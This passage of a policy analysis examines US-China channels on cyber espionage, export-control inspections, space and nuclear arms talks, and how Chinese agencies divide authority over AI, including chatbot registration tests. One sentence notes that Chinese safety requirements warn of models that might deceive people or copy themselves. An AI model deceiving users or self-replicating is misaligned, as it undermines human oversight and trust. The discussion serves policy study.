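The State Department and the MFA remained responsible for discussing how states should behave in cyberspace. Their senior experts' group met in Washington on 11 May 2016, led by Painter and by Wang Qun, head of the MFA's arms-control department. On paper, this group was the better-staffed body for dealing with state hacking. Its participants included both countries' defence ministries, the MPS, the CAC, MIIT and the US departments of Justice and Homeland Security, according to Creemers (2016), a researcher on Chinese internet policy.

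The experts were supposed to meet twice a year, and they agreed to hold a second meeting within six months, according to Xinhua's *China, US discuss intl norms of state behavior in cyberspace* (2016). Neither government appears to have announced a second meeting. The June 2016 summary of the ministerial dialogue mentions the group, but the December summary does not.

The channel that included soldiers stalled, while the one without them continued. The most likely reason is that the police had cases to work on. Officers in both countries wanted to catch people who distributed child pornography or tricked companies into wiring them money, whatever they thought of each other's governments. The experts met only to discuss a subject on which their governments disagreed, and no other work depended on their meetings. Timing may also have contributed, since the six months ran out in November 2016,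 when Americans were electing a new president.

### Counting the intrusions

The most detailed public count comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, the American security company that had bought Mandiant. FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or otherwise supporting Chinese state interests, and found 262 cases since early 2013 in which one of them had broken into a victim's network. Of these cases, 182 were in the United States and 80 were in 25 other countries. The data came from Mandiant's investigations, networks that FireEye monitored for clients, and FireEye's products. FireEye thought this gave a reasonable picture, but the count depended on who its customers were and what its tools could detect.

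The number of intrusions active in a given month fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). A break-in that lasted a year would presumably be counted in twelve monthly totals, so some of the fall may be due to companies removing intruders faster, as well as to fewer getting in.

FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the accord. Hacking fell further just before Xi's visit, and FireEye's analysts thought Beijing might have arranged this to avoid bad publicity. But hacking continued afterwards, and 13 of the groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four semiconductor companies, although FireEye did not see them take any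 data.

It is hard to say whether any of this broke the accord, because a violation would depend on whether the intruders were working for a state and whether their motives were economic. Laura Galante, FireEye's director of threat intelligence, said that both were difficult to know, according to Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016).

American officials later gave two different accounts of Chinese hacking. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative, whose office negotiates trade agreements, finished an investigation of Chinese technology practices. Asia Times quotes its conclusion that China "continues its policy and practice, spanning more than a decade" of hacking American firms for commercial information. Trump's memorandum ordering action on tariffs, published in the Federal Register (2018), includes the same finding. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior cybersecurity adviser at the National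 Security Agency (NSA), accused China of violating the accord but said that attacks had dropped "dramatically" after it, according to Reuters' *China violating anti-hacking agreement*. Bloomberg's *China Violating Cyber Agreement With U.S., NSA Official Says* reported that he had seen China's behaviour "erode in the last year".

Joyce is the better source on the decline because he had access to the NSA's intelligence and acknowledged the drop even while accusing China, whereas the trade office was building a case for tariffs. The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to, since a government can continue a practice while doing much less of it. The State Department was more cautious than either. Months after the trade office had declared a violation, the department would say only that it was "monitoring" China's adherence, according to *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to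 '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018).

Criminal charges in these years pointed increasingly to the MSS. In November 2017 the Justice Department indicted three people from Boyusec, a Chinese security company, for hacking Moody's Analytics, Siemens and the satellite-positioning firm Trimble. Prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government in that case, but private researchers had already linked the company to the MSS. In October 2018 prosecutors charged officers of the ministry's Jiangsu branch over the theft of jet-engine technology. That December they charged two men who had allegedly worked with its Tianjin bureau to break into firms that run other companies' computer systems. The hacking in the jet-engine case ended before the accord, so it is poor evidence that China resumed hacking afterward, but it shows that the MSS was already hacking companies while attention was on the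 PLA.

### Why the hacking fell and then returned

The decline in intrusions began in mid-2014, so neither the accord nor the threat of sanctions, which dates from 2015, can have started it. The indictment of the five officers fits the timing much better, and FireEye counts it among the likely causes. If that is right, the charges that ended the working group did more to reduce hacking than the group had. Intrusions fell while the working group was suspended, from May 2014 until Meng's visit, which makes it hard to credit the change of counterparts for the decline.

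Xi's reorganisation of the PLA is also consistent with the fall in the numbers. In February 2014 he took charge of a new Party group on internet security, and his anti-corruption campaign punished officers who used state resources for their own purposes, which would include stealing secrets to order for a company. He didn't move the army's cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force until the end of December 2015. That was too late to explain why the numbers began to fall, but it may help explain why they stayed low.

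The theft may also have continued without FireEye seeing it. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may have already planned to shift espionage from noisy PLA hackers to more skilled MSS operators, and taken diplomatic credit for the lull during the change. The later indictments make this plausible. However, FireEye found no coordinated change in the groups' methods, and some hackers changed targets instead of disappearing. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016) cites a researcher at the security company Kaspersky who said that from late 2015, groups using Chinese-language tools turned to government agencies and technology firms in Russia, as well as targets in India, Japan and South Korea.

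The effect of the accord is hard to separate from that of the sanctions threat, which brought Meng to Washington. Together they probably explain the drop just before Xi's visit and some of the restraint over the next year or two. Most of the overall decline seems to have come earlier, because PLA units had been exposed and Xi wanted to control them.

The relapse has two main explanations. One is that the MSS had finished taking over and started operating. The other is that worsening relations removed China's reason for restraint, as the Trump administration limited Chinese investment, shut out Chinese telecoms companies and imposed tariffs. Joyce's dates, from late 2017 to late 2018, fit both explanations. But the trade office had described continuing intrusions before its investigation led Trump to impose tariffs, so those tariffs cannot have caused the whole relapse.

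Neither explanation has much to do with which agencies were talking. American law enforcement officials still had a dialogue with their Chinese counterparts in 2017, when the hacking picked up. The MSS had attended the ministerial dialogue since its first round, just as PLA officers had attended the talks of 2013, and the Justice Department was about to charge MSS contractors and officers. An agency can learn at a meeting what the other government is complaining about, but it changes its behaviour when its own leaders tell it to.

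The new counterparts did make a difference to police work. Within about a year, Guo and the two American departments had a procedure for requests, a shared list of cases and a working hotline, none of which diplomats could have run themselves. But nobody can say how much the change of agencies contributed, because in the same few weeks of 2015 Washington threatened sanctions, Xi took a personal interest and a summit imposed a deadline. A comparison with other countries may be more useful. China also made the promise about commercial theft to Australia, Britain and Canada, whose ministries and dealings with Beijing all differ. Once Xi was willing to make the promise, it does not seem to have mattered much which agencies negotiated it.

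The PLA remained outside the law enforcement channel. After Trump and Xi replaced that channel in 2017, the US military still seemed to want more chances to talk to Chinese officers about cyberspace, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations*. American experts worried about misperception and miscalculation. When they asked how far articles by Chinese defence analysts reflected official thinking, they were told to stick to official documents, which gave no guidance on the problem.

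## Export-control, space and nuclear talks where one side lacked the mandate

American inspections of technology sold to China followed the opposite pattern from the cyber talks. The same two ministries have handled the inspections since 2004, but in 2022 Washington made the consequences of obstructing them more severe.

### American inspectors in Chinese companies

The US Commerce Department licenses exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A Chinese buyer may say it wants a powerful computer for weather forecasting, but officials in Washington cannot tell whether the machine ends up in a weapons laboratory. Commerce therefore sends staff to visit buyers, either before it approves a sale or after the goods arrive. On the later visits, staff verify where an item is and how the buyer uses it, according to the auditing office of Congress (GAO, 2004).

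American officials have no powers inside China, so they need the Chinese government to arrange each visit to check on exported technology. Beijing frustrated attempts to make these visits for years, according to USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). In April 2004, Commerce and MOFCOM agreed on procedures for the visits and on consultations when problems arose. In October, Kenneth Juster, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told reporters that visits had become more routine. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs Commerce's export controls, said in its annual report that the understanding resolved a long-standing issue.

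The issue of end-use visits, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes to find out whether anyone has diverted American goods, came up again. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) is a fair match for BIS on paper, since it administers China's own export controls and could schedule the visits, but its job is to promote trade and look after Chinese companies. It gains little by helping foreign officials collect evidence that could put those companies on a blacklist.

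MOFCOM's limited authority may have added to the trouble. In October 2022 BIS published the names of 31 Chinese organisations that it had been unable to check. They included Yangtze Memory Technologies, a leading maker of memory chips, along with three universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Chemistry. MOFCOM does not run universities or research institutes, so it would have needed other authorities' help to arrange some of these checks.

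A ministry can block an inspection without refusing it outright. *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that listed the 31 names, describes host governments that leave requests unanswered, prevent officials from scheduling a check or refuse to schedule it in time. The rule does not state how long checks in China took. A listing does not always mean that a government obstructed a check, because BIS also counts a check as unsatisfactory if it cannot find the company at its stated address or if the company cannot produce the goods.

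### The deadlines of October 2022

BIS keeps two relevant lists. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions to ship to a company on the Unverified List, and they need a written statement from the company before sending it goods that require no licence. The Entity List is harsher because exporters need a licence for all items specified in a company's entry, which also sets how strictly officials will judge applications.

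Before October 2022, a foreign government that stalled an inspection might leave a company on the milder Unverified List indefinitely. The new rule, issued on 7 October, made a host government's "sustained lack of cooperation" a ground for moving the company to the Entity List, even if the company had done nothing wrong. A memorandum issued the same day added a timetable, according to commentary on JD Supra. If a check had not taken place within 60 days of a request, BIS would start putting the company on the Unverified List. If the host government still prevented the check for another 60 days, BIS would start the process for the Entity List. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second period began at once and ended in early December, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*.

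A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, in some cases, the Treasury adds a company to the Entity List by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote. A single department can therefore keep a company on the list after MOFCOM has changed its mind.

The penalty fell on the companies, although the Chinese government controlled the visits. The penalty probably worked because a manufacturer about to lose its American suppliers had a strong reason to ask MOFCOM to let the inspectors in, and MOFCOM, whose job is to promote trade, had reason to listen.

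Within months, Commerce removed 27 entities from the Unverified List after verifying them. In the same round of decisions, it added dozens of Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies* describes the removals as consistent with the new policy on checks. In August 2023, Commerce removed another 27 Chinese companies from the Unverified List.

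Some of this improvement may have had other causes. BIS removed nine Chinese organisations on the day it issued the rule, so some cooperation predated the deadlines. Biden and Xi held their Bali summit in November 2022, during the second 60-day period, and the improvement in relations may have made Beijing more cooperative. China then lifted its pandemic restrictions at the end of the year, which made travel easier for inspectors. The August removals came on the day Washington announced that Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, would visit Beijing, which led The Washington Times (2023) to call them a goodwill gesture. BIS's rules allow a removal only when a company has shown it is a legitimate and reliable buyer, but officials can still choose when to announce one.

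Even so, the episode is better evidence than the 2015 cyber accord for the effect of an incentive. The Chinese ministry involved was the same before and after, so a change of counterpart cannot explain the improvement. The episode is more limited as evidence of the quality of verification, because a visit arranged weeks ahead can confirm that a machine is where the buyer said it would be, but not what the buyer did with it the month before.

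### An exchange with nothing to negotiate

On 28 August 2023 Raimondo and Wang Wentao, the Chinese commerce minister, agreed to set up an information exchange on export control enforcement. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2023), its first meeting was to take place at MOFCOM the next day at the assistant secretary level. Matthew Axelrod, BIS's top enforcement official, led the US side. The ministers also created a separate working group on commercial issues, which was to meet twice a year one level higher, under vice-ministers.

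Neither delegation could change an export control. Raimondo told reporters that "we are not compromising or negotiating in matters of national security", according to PBS's *U.S., China agree to talk export controls*, and presented the exchange as a way to be transparent about enforcement. Wang wanted a more favourable policy environment for trade and investment. At the first meeting, the Americans explained how they expected inspections to happen, as Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported, and Raimondo predicted that export controls would remain the two governments' biggest disagreement.

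The two sides therefore still had different purposes, but this did less harm because the task was small. The US officials who request inspections could explain their rules to the Chinese ministry that schedules them without needing authority over the new American controls on advanced chips, which Beijing most wanted to discuss. The exchange began ten months after the deadlines, so it cannot have produced the first round of improvement.

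### Space talks with NASA in a supporting role

The United States and China both have space agencies, but in 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies. The ban is named after Frank Wolf, the Republican congressman behind it, and Congress has renewed it in later spending laws. Later versions allow a particular activity if NASA first certifies to Congress that the activity would not pass sensitive technology or information to China. NASA can also take part in multilateral bodies alongside Chinese officials.

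The ban did not cover the State Department, so American diplomats took the lead. In June 2015, at an annual meeting of senior ministers, the two governments agreed to hold regular consultations on civil space, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S., China Agree to Bilateral Civil Space Cooperation Dialogue* (2015). The first was in Beijing on 28 September. Its agenda included each country's space policy, orbital debris and cooperation on observing the Earth from space, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S., China Hold First Civil Space Dialogue Meeting* (2015).

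At the second meeting of the U.S.-China Space Dialogue, in Washington on 20 October 2016, the State Department led for the United States, with NASA among the supporting agencies, and the China National Space Administration (CNSA) represented China, according to SpaceRef's *The Second Meeting of the U.S.-China Space Dialogue*. The American diplomats could exchange information and agree on subjects for further talks, but they did not run any spacecraft. NASA could not commit its spacecraft to a joint project without going through Congress.

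The mismatch was one of authority rather than function, even though a foreign ministry sat opposite a space agency. The United States already has the right institution, but Congress has taken away part of its mandate. Only Congress can restore it, so sending a more senior American delegate would have made no difference.

NASA's participation drew objections even though it had only a supporting role. After the first meeting, John Culberson, a Texas Republican who then chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, promised to "vigorously enforce" the prohibitions. NASA replied that it had acted within the law, but it had not told him about the meeting, according to an essay in The Space Review. Because NASA depended on his subcommittee for its budget, it had good reason to say little at the next meeting.

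Even without the ban, NASA would have no exact counterpart in China. CNSA coordinates China's civil programme and represents it abroad, but the military runs the astronaut programme. In a debate published by the Aerospace Corporation (2025), an American space research organisation, Cheng defended the Wolf Amendment partly because cooperation would mean working with the Chinese military, which has an outsized role in space. He also argued that the restrictions are narrow and leave many other ways to engage China, and that more civil cooperation should follow real changes in Chinese conduct.

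Cheng is right that the ban leaves room for some contact. In early 2021, NASA and CNSA exchanged data on the orbits of their Mars spacecraft to reduce the risk of a collision. But it is less clear whether agencies that are rarely allowed to work together can build the habits that such an exchange needs in an emergency. Cheng's argument about the military also applies only to some subjects. Debris threatens both countries' satellites whoever operates them, so an exchange about debris might be more useful if it reaches the PLA through CNSA.

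In 2015 the ministers kept military questions out of the civil dialogue by assigning space security to separate talks, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *U.S. and China Talk Civil Space Cooperation* (2015). In those talks Frank Rose, an assistant secretary of state, met Wang Qun, the head of the MFA's arms-control department, who also led the Chinese team in the cyber norms talks of 2016. SpaceWar's *China, U.S. hold first dialogue on outer space safety* reports that they discussed space policy, cooperation on safety and multilateral initiatives, and agreed to meet again before the end of the year. Their titles matched well, but neither man's office operated satellites or anti-satellite weapons.

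The Wolf Amendment may affect AI more directly than its focus on space suggests, because it also covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which now works on AI. Before the office could run a joint programme with a Chinese ministry, its lawyers would have to decide whether the ban applied and, if so, whether the office could make the required certification.

### Nuclear talks led by diplomats

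On 6 November 2023 Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, hosted talks with Sun Xiaobo, head of the MFA's Department of Arms Control, which now has a leading part in China's AI diplomacy. *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (Kuramitsu 2023) describes the meeting as the first of its kind in nearly five years. The two officials had similar ranks and jobs.

The two sides had come with different aims. The Americans wanted to know more about China's growing nuclear arsenal, which the Pentagon put at about 500 warheads and expected to pass 1,000 by 2030. They also proposed advance notice of missile launches, a crisis hotline and steps to avoid dangerous encounters in space. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary, *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023), lists broader subjects, such as the Non-Proliferation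 Treaty, export control and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. It stresses mutual respect and does not mention the size of China's arsenal.

A senior American official told Reuters (*US says China reveals little in arms control talks*) that the Chinese delegation at the meeting "did not respond substantively" to questions about nuclear doctrine, policies and budgets. The official called the meeting constructive mainly because it took place.

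Whether the PLA took part is uncertain. The Chinese summary names only Sun and Stewart. In the Arms Control Association's interview *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024), Stewart said that the United States had deliberately brought officials from several agencies and that the Chinese had "to a certain degree, different agencies involved". She did not mention the military. Zhao (2024), in *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China*, wrote that substantive talks would need Chinese defence-policy officials and ideally military officers alongside the usual diplomats. This implies that they had been absent or had played little part, but he does not say so outright. Most likely, other agencies attended but nobody was ready to speak for the nuclear forces.

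The two sides' authority did not match, because the PLA, not the MFA, would have to supply the information if China agreed to announce its missile launches. Stewart said the Chinese "couldn't" answer many questions, which could mean that Sun lacked the facts or lacked permission to share them. Permission seems the more important obstacle, since China already has a launch-notification agreement with Russia. Beijing can evidently get its diplomats and missile forces to work together when its leaders want an agreement.

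Zhao argues that Xi has concentrated decisions in his own hands and that officials have sidelined China's nuclear experts, many of whom are puzzled by the build-up. If he is right, sending the implementing body would have solved only part of the problem, because a PLA general could have described the missiles but might not have been able to explain what they were for.

### Why Beijing stopped the nuclear talks

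China announced on 17 July 2024 that it would hold off on a second round. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said the United States had kept selling arms to Taiwan despite China's protests and had done other things that damaged China's core interests and mutual trust (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). He said this had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" and that the responsibility lay entirely with Washington. He added that China remained open to further talks if the United States respected its core interests.

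The State Department rejected the link between arms control and other disputes. Its spokesman, Matthew Miller, called China's suspension of arms talks unfortunate and said China was following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes continued, according to AFP's *US regrets China decision to suspend arms talks* (2024). He argued that this undermined strategic stability and made an arms race more likely.

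The dates fit the Chinese explanation only partly. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists the arms packages that Washington had approved since the November meeting: $300 million in December, $75 million in February, and two in June worth $300 million and $360 million. But according to *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024), Bonnie Jenkins, an under secretary of state, told senators on 15 May that China had declined a second meeting and had not given a substantive answer to the three proposals. The June sales came later, so they cannot explain why China stopped engaging, though the earlier ones might.

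Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why*, thinks Beijing suspended the talks for wider reasons, including American tariffs, limits on technology and military activity near China. He also cites an unofficial meeting in Shanghai, four months after the official one, that left some experienced Chinese participants discouraged. One told his organisation that the chance to avoid an arms race was gone. Kulacki considers it highly likely that their views, which reached senior officials in summary, influenced the decision. He offers no direct evidence of that influence, but Lin's reference to other American conduct supports the claim that Beijing had wider reasons.

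Beijing kept up some contact with Washington. In May 2024 its officials attended the Geneva meeting on AI, and nuclear weapons were on the agenda when the two defence chiefs met in Singapore. China's leaders seem to have chosen the nuclear channel to suspend because it was worth little to them. The Americans mostly used it to ask for more openness, and had shown no sign of offering what Beijing wanted, a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

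Mandates help explain why the November meeting had so little substance, but politics ended the talks. Sun and Stewart could have met again in the spring with the same delegations and limits on what they could say. Including PLA officers could not have kept the talks going once the leadership had decided to stop them.

Washington has tried again in 2026. An American delegation was due to discuss nuclear weapons with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Delegation to Meet Chinese Counterparts in Geneva* (2026). Trump said he had raised arms control with Xi in Beijing in May. Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) reported that by October his administration was pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. On 15 October the Chinese embassy in Washington said arms-control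 consultations were possible if the United States respected Beijing's key interests, according to Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. That is close to the condition Lin set in 2024. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) nevertheless points to three-way talks ahead.

Visits to nuclear sites would raise the same problem as visits to factories, but the United States would have much less leverage. The MFA could negotiate the terms, but the PLA would have to open its missile bases. Commerce could press MOFCOM by threatening suppliers that Chinese companies needed to stay in business. Chinese missile brigades do not buy their equipment from the United States, so Washington would have to offer something in return, most obviously access to its own sites.

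## How China divided AI among its agencies, 2017 to 2026

No Chinese agency controls AI the way the PLA controls the country's nuclear missiles. Since 2017, China's leaders have given powers over AI to one body after another, usually letting the earlier ones keep part of their role, and have published only some of these decisions. The regulations are public and list the agencies that issued them, but how those agencies settle disagreements is mostly hidden. Sheehan, who relies partly on what people in China have told him, warns that some of his account is informed speculation.

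### From research plans to binding rules

In July 2017 the State Council published the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) led its implementation and was probably its main author. MOST funds research, so it suited a technology that was still mostly in laboratories. In principles for governing AI published in 2019 and ethical norms published in 2021, its expert committees asked developers to be fair and to keep their systems controllable, but no company needed MOST's permission to release a product.

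The internet regulator, the CAC, already had that kind of power over websites and apps, and extended it to AI. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, those on deepfakes in January 2023, those on chatbots and other generative AI that August, and those on labels for AI-generated content in September 2025. For most of this time the CAC concentrated on political content, which it calls "content security". China's strongest powers over AI went to a body that specialises in online speech, apparently because the Party's first worries about AI were about online speech.

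### How a chatbot gets permission to launch

The 2023 rules cover generative AI services that companies offer to the public in China. Before launch, a company must register any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots. Asia Society describes this registration as the main way generative AI services get clearance.

A company in Hangzhou that wants to launch a chatbot first tests the model against a set of security requirements, or pays a laboratory to do so. The requirements come from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC's guidance. TC260 published them in February 2024 as *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, and a national standard based on them followed in 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values",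 discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive services such as medical advice.

Staff read a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable for the model to pass. They then ask the model at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of another sample, which includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Without this last limit, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

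The company sends its results, question bank and list of blocked keywords to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews them and tests the model. If the office is satisfied, it forwards the application to the national CAC for a decision. Another company that builds an app on the registered model goes through a lighter procedure with its own provincial office. After launch, the CAC can order a company to correct or suspend its service.

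This power is considerable, but it does not cover models that a company or institute develops and uses without offering them to the Chinese public. This gap matters for talks with the United States, because a laboratory could train a model that is very good at hacking and use it internally without registering it. The 2024 requirements told developers to be careful with models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to watch for models helping with malicious software and biological weapons, but none of the pass marks measures these risks.

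In the past two years or so, the CAC and the bodies under it have turned to other dangers, including psychological harm, cyber attacks that use AI, and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. TC260 has a new working group on AI safety, WG9, which Sheehan expects to become important in how China handles the risks of the most advanced models. If the CAC required models to pass a WG9 test before registration, it could block a model that is dangerous in the sense American evaluators usually mean.

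### What the industry ministry adds

MIIT co-signs the CAC's AI regulations and does much of the technical work behind them. Its best-known AI institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests and certifies AI products, and its standards bodies write specifications for AI in industry. A CAICT certificate may help a company win customers, but the company still needs to register with the CAC before it can launch a public chatbot. The engineers who could compare test results with Americans therefore mostly work for MIIT rather than for the CAC, which decides whether a chatbot can launch.

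Asia Society doubts that China's technical institutes have the ties to cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies needed to test models under classified conditions. The institutes also don't seem to work as closely with Chinese developers as the US government's CAISI does with American ones. These are outsiders' impressions, and China would probably keep such arrangements secret.

MIIT leads on AI in industry. In January 2026 eight departments issued a plan for AI in manufacturing. The plan aims for a guaranteed supply of core AI technologies by 2027. Science and Technology Daily's *China Sets Date for AI-Industry Integration* (2026) lists MIIT first among the eight, ahead of the CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC).

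### The reorganisation of 2023

In March 2023 the Party revived the Central Science and Technology Commission and made MOST serve as its office. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, became the commission's chairman, and the science minister, Yin Hejun, directs its office. MOST used to answer mainly to the State Council, but it now serves a Party commission, much as the CAC does, and so has a more direct route to the top leaders.

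At the same time, MOST gave up some work, including agricultural science, to concentrate on strategy, planning and reform of the research system. People in China have told Sheehan that MOST is supposed to be "the OSTP of China", after the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The comparison is loose, because MOST has a larger role than OSTP in allocating money.

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) now has a smaller role in regulating AI. It had led the push for compulsory ethics reviews of sensitive research, including AI research, but the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) took the lead when the requirement became a final regulation in 2025. MOST gained access to China's leaders but lost influence over the rules companies must follow. An American who wanted those leaders to hear how quickly AI might advance would still have good reason to talk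 to MOST, but could not expect it to change a testing requirement.

### A coordinator that nobody announced

Before 2023 the NDRC was involved in AI mainly through a project to build data centres in western China to serve the richer east. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 alarmed China's leaders, who had spent two years tightening control over technology companies. As they shifted towards helping the industry, they apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries.

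No public document gives the NDRC this job. Sheehan has heard that one of its vice-chairs leads a cross-government working group, but could not confirm it. Asia Society mentions a reported leading group on semiconductors whose office is at the NDRC. The group's AI section is under Huang Ru, a microelectronics specialist and NDRC vice-chair. The two accounts may describe the same arrangement, but neither Sheehan nor Asia Society connects them.

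In April 2023 the CAC alone published the draft rules on generative AI, which would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. Seven bodies, with the NDRC listed second, issued the final version that July, which required providers only to take effective measures to improve the data. The change is some evidence that the leadership had brought in an agency that cared more about growth, although the CAC also received public comments on the draft and may have softened it for other reasons. The NDRC has since been the second signatory on several key rules, but it was not among the four bodies that issued the labelling rules in March 2025, so if it coordinates all AI policy, it does not sign all the rules.

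In August 2025 the State Council issued the AI+ plan to spread AI through the economy, and officially put the NDRC in charge of carrying it out. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, described the current priorities in November 2026. According to Yicai, a Chinese business news service, they include using AI in mining, work at heights and disaster relief, and building national test sites in manufacturing, energy, transport and health care. The NDRC's mandate is large, but it is to get people to use AI, which takes different skills from judging whether a model is safe.

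The NDRC also oversees the National Data Administration, which the government created in 2023 to make more data available to businesses. The new agency took over some of the CAC's authority over data, though its first director came from the CAC, perhaps as a compromise.

### Who has which power

The table shows the situation in late 2026. The third column names the leader or Party body with the most influence over each agency. These choices are partly a matter of judgement, because formal portfolios and personal ties do not always match.

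| Body | What it can order, test or sign | Leader or Party body above it | Dealings with foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Registers, tests and suspends public AI services | Cai Qi | Hosts conferences, but has little experience with foreign regulators |
| MIIT | Sets industrial standards, tests through its institutes, co-signs AI rules | Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier | Some, often through its institutes |
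| NDRC | Directs plans and investment, co-signs AI rules | Ding Xuexiang formally, He Lifeng through personal ties | Increasing |
| MOST | Funds and plans research, advises the leadership | Ding Xuexiang | Attends international AI summits |
| Foreign Ministry (MFA) | Negotiates for China, but cannot regulate AI | Wang Yi, under the Central Foreign Affairs Commission | Constant |
| Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) | Controls exports and applies trade measures | He Lifeng | Constant, mainly on trade |
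| Public Security (MPS) | Enforces network security and investigates crime | Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission | Police cooperation |
| State Security (MSS) | Gathers intelligence and helps to assess cyber vulnerabilities | Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission | Very little in public |
| PLA | Develops and uses military AI | Xi Jinping, through the Central Military Commission | Military channels |

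The NDRC is unusual because two vice premiers have influence over it. Ding has formal responsibility. But He Lifeng, who heads the Chinese delegation in the 2026 dialogue, held senior posts there from 2014 to 2022, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie now runs it. Asia Society thinks Xi has deliberately divided responsibility for AI among senior leaders. If so, the division protects Xi's position, and he is unlikely to end it to make negotiations easier.

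The MPS and the CAC overlap in cybersecurity. The MPS's Cybersecurity Protection Bureau runs the graded protection system, under which organisations rank their networks by importance and give the higher-ranked ones stronger security. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the police could investigate the break-in and check whether the hospital had met its obligations, while the CAC could act against the company that offered the agent. The MSS might also take an interest if it suspected a foreign government was involved.

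The military has its own way of following civilian AI. The Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission runs rapid response groups, set up in 2018, which look for useful commercial technology in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen. Public records suggest that the groups kept working through Xi's purges. They can report a new model's military uses up the chain of command without involving any civilian regulator.

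### The Foreign Ministry and its AI coordinator

The MFA announced the May 2026 agreement to start a dialogue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue* in AI Safety in China, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy. The ministry's Department of Arms Control brings together AI work that would otherwise be split among regional and subject departments. The department head's title, coordinator for AI affairs, could mislead an American negotiator, because the job is to coordinate AI work within the MFA, not across the government.

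Suppose the MFA agreed that both countries would test new models for their ability to help make biological weapons. It would have to persuade the CAC to make the test part of registration, TC260 to write the standard, and probably MIIT to lend the institutes. If the agreement also covered military models, the Central Military Commission would have to issue an order. The MFA could not order any of these steps. If another agency objected, the MFA's main recourse would be to take the matter to the Central Foreign Affairs Commission or to Xi.

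Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, sits on the Politburo, so he can put a case to the other leaders on roughly equal terms with a vice premier. But the Foreign Ministry still lacks the budget to make other agencies cooperate.

Experts outside the government have proposed ideas for the talks. In May 2026 Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Four months later the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Others had made similar suggestions, so officials may not have taken the idea from Xiao, but people outside the government had worked on it before the agreement. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also supported exchanging evaluation methods and incident reports, but warned that China would not accept rules that Washington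 alone had defined.

### An association in place of an institute

Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced models in 2023, and other countries followed. In 2024 the Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of an international network of these institutes. Foreign contacts told China that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Chinese specialists worried about AI safety began pressing the government to create one.

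According to Sheehan, the bureaucracy debated this through the late summer and autumn, and several parts of it competed to control the new body. China eventually chose an association of existing organisations, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and MIIT's CAICT. The association let China take part in international discussions without deciding which agency should control the testing of advanced models. That is probably why China chose it, although nobody has published the reasoning.

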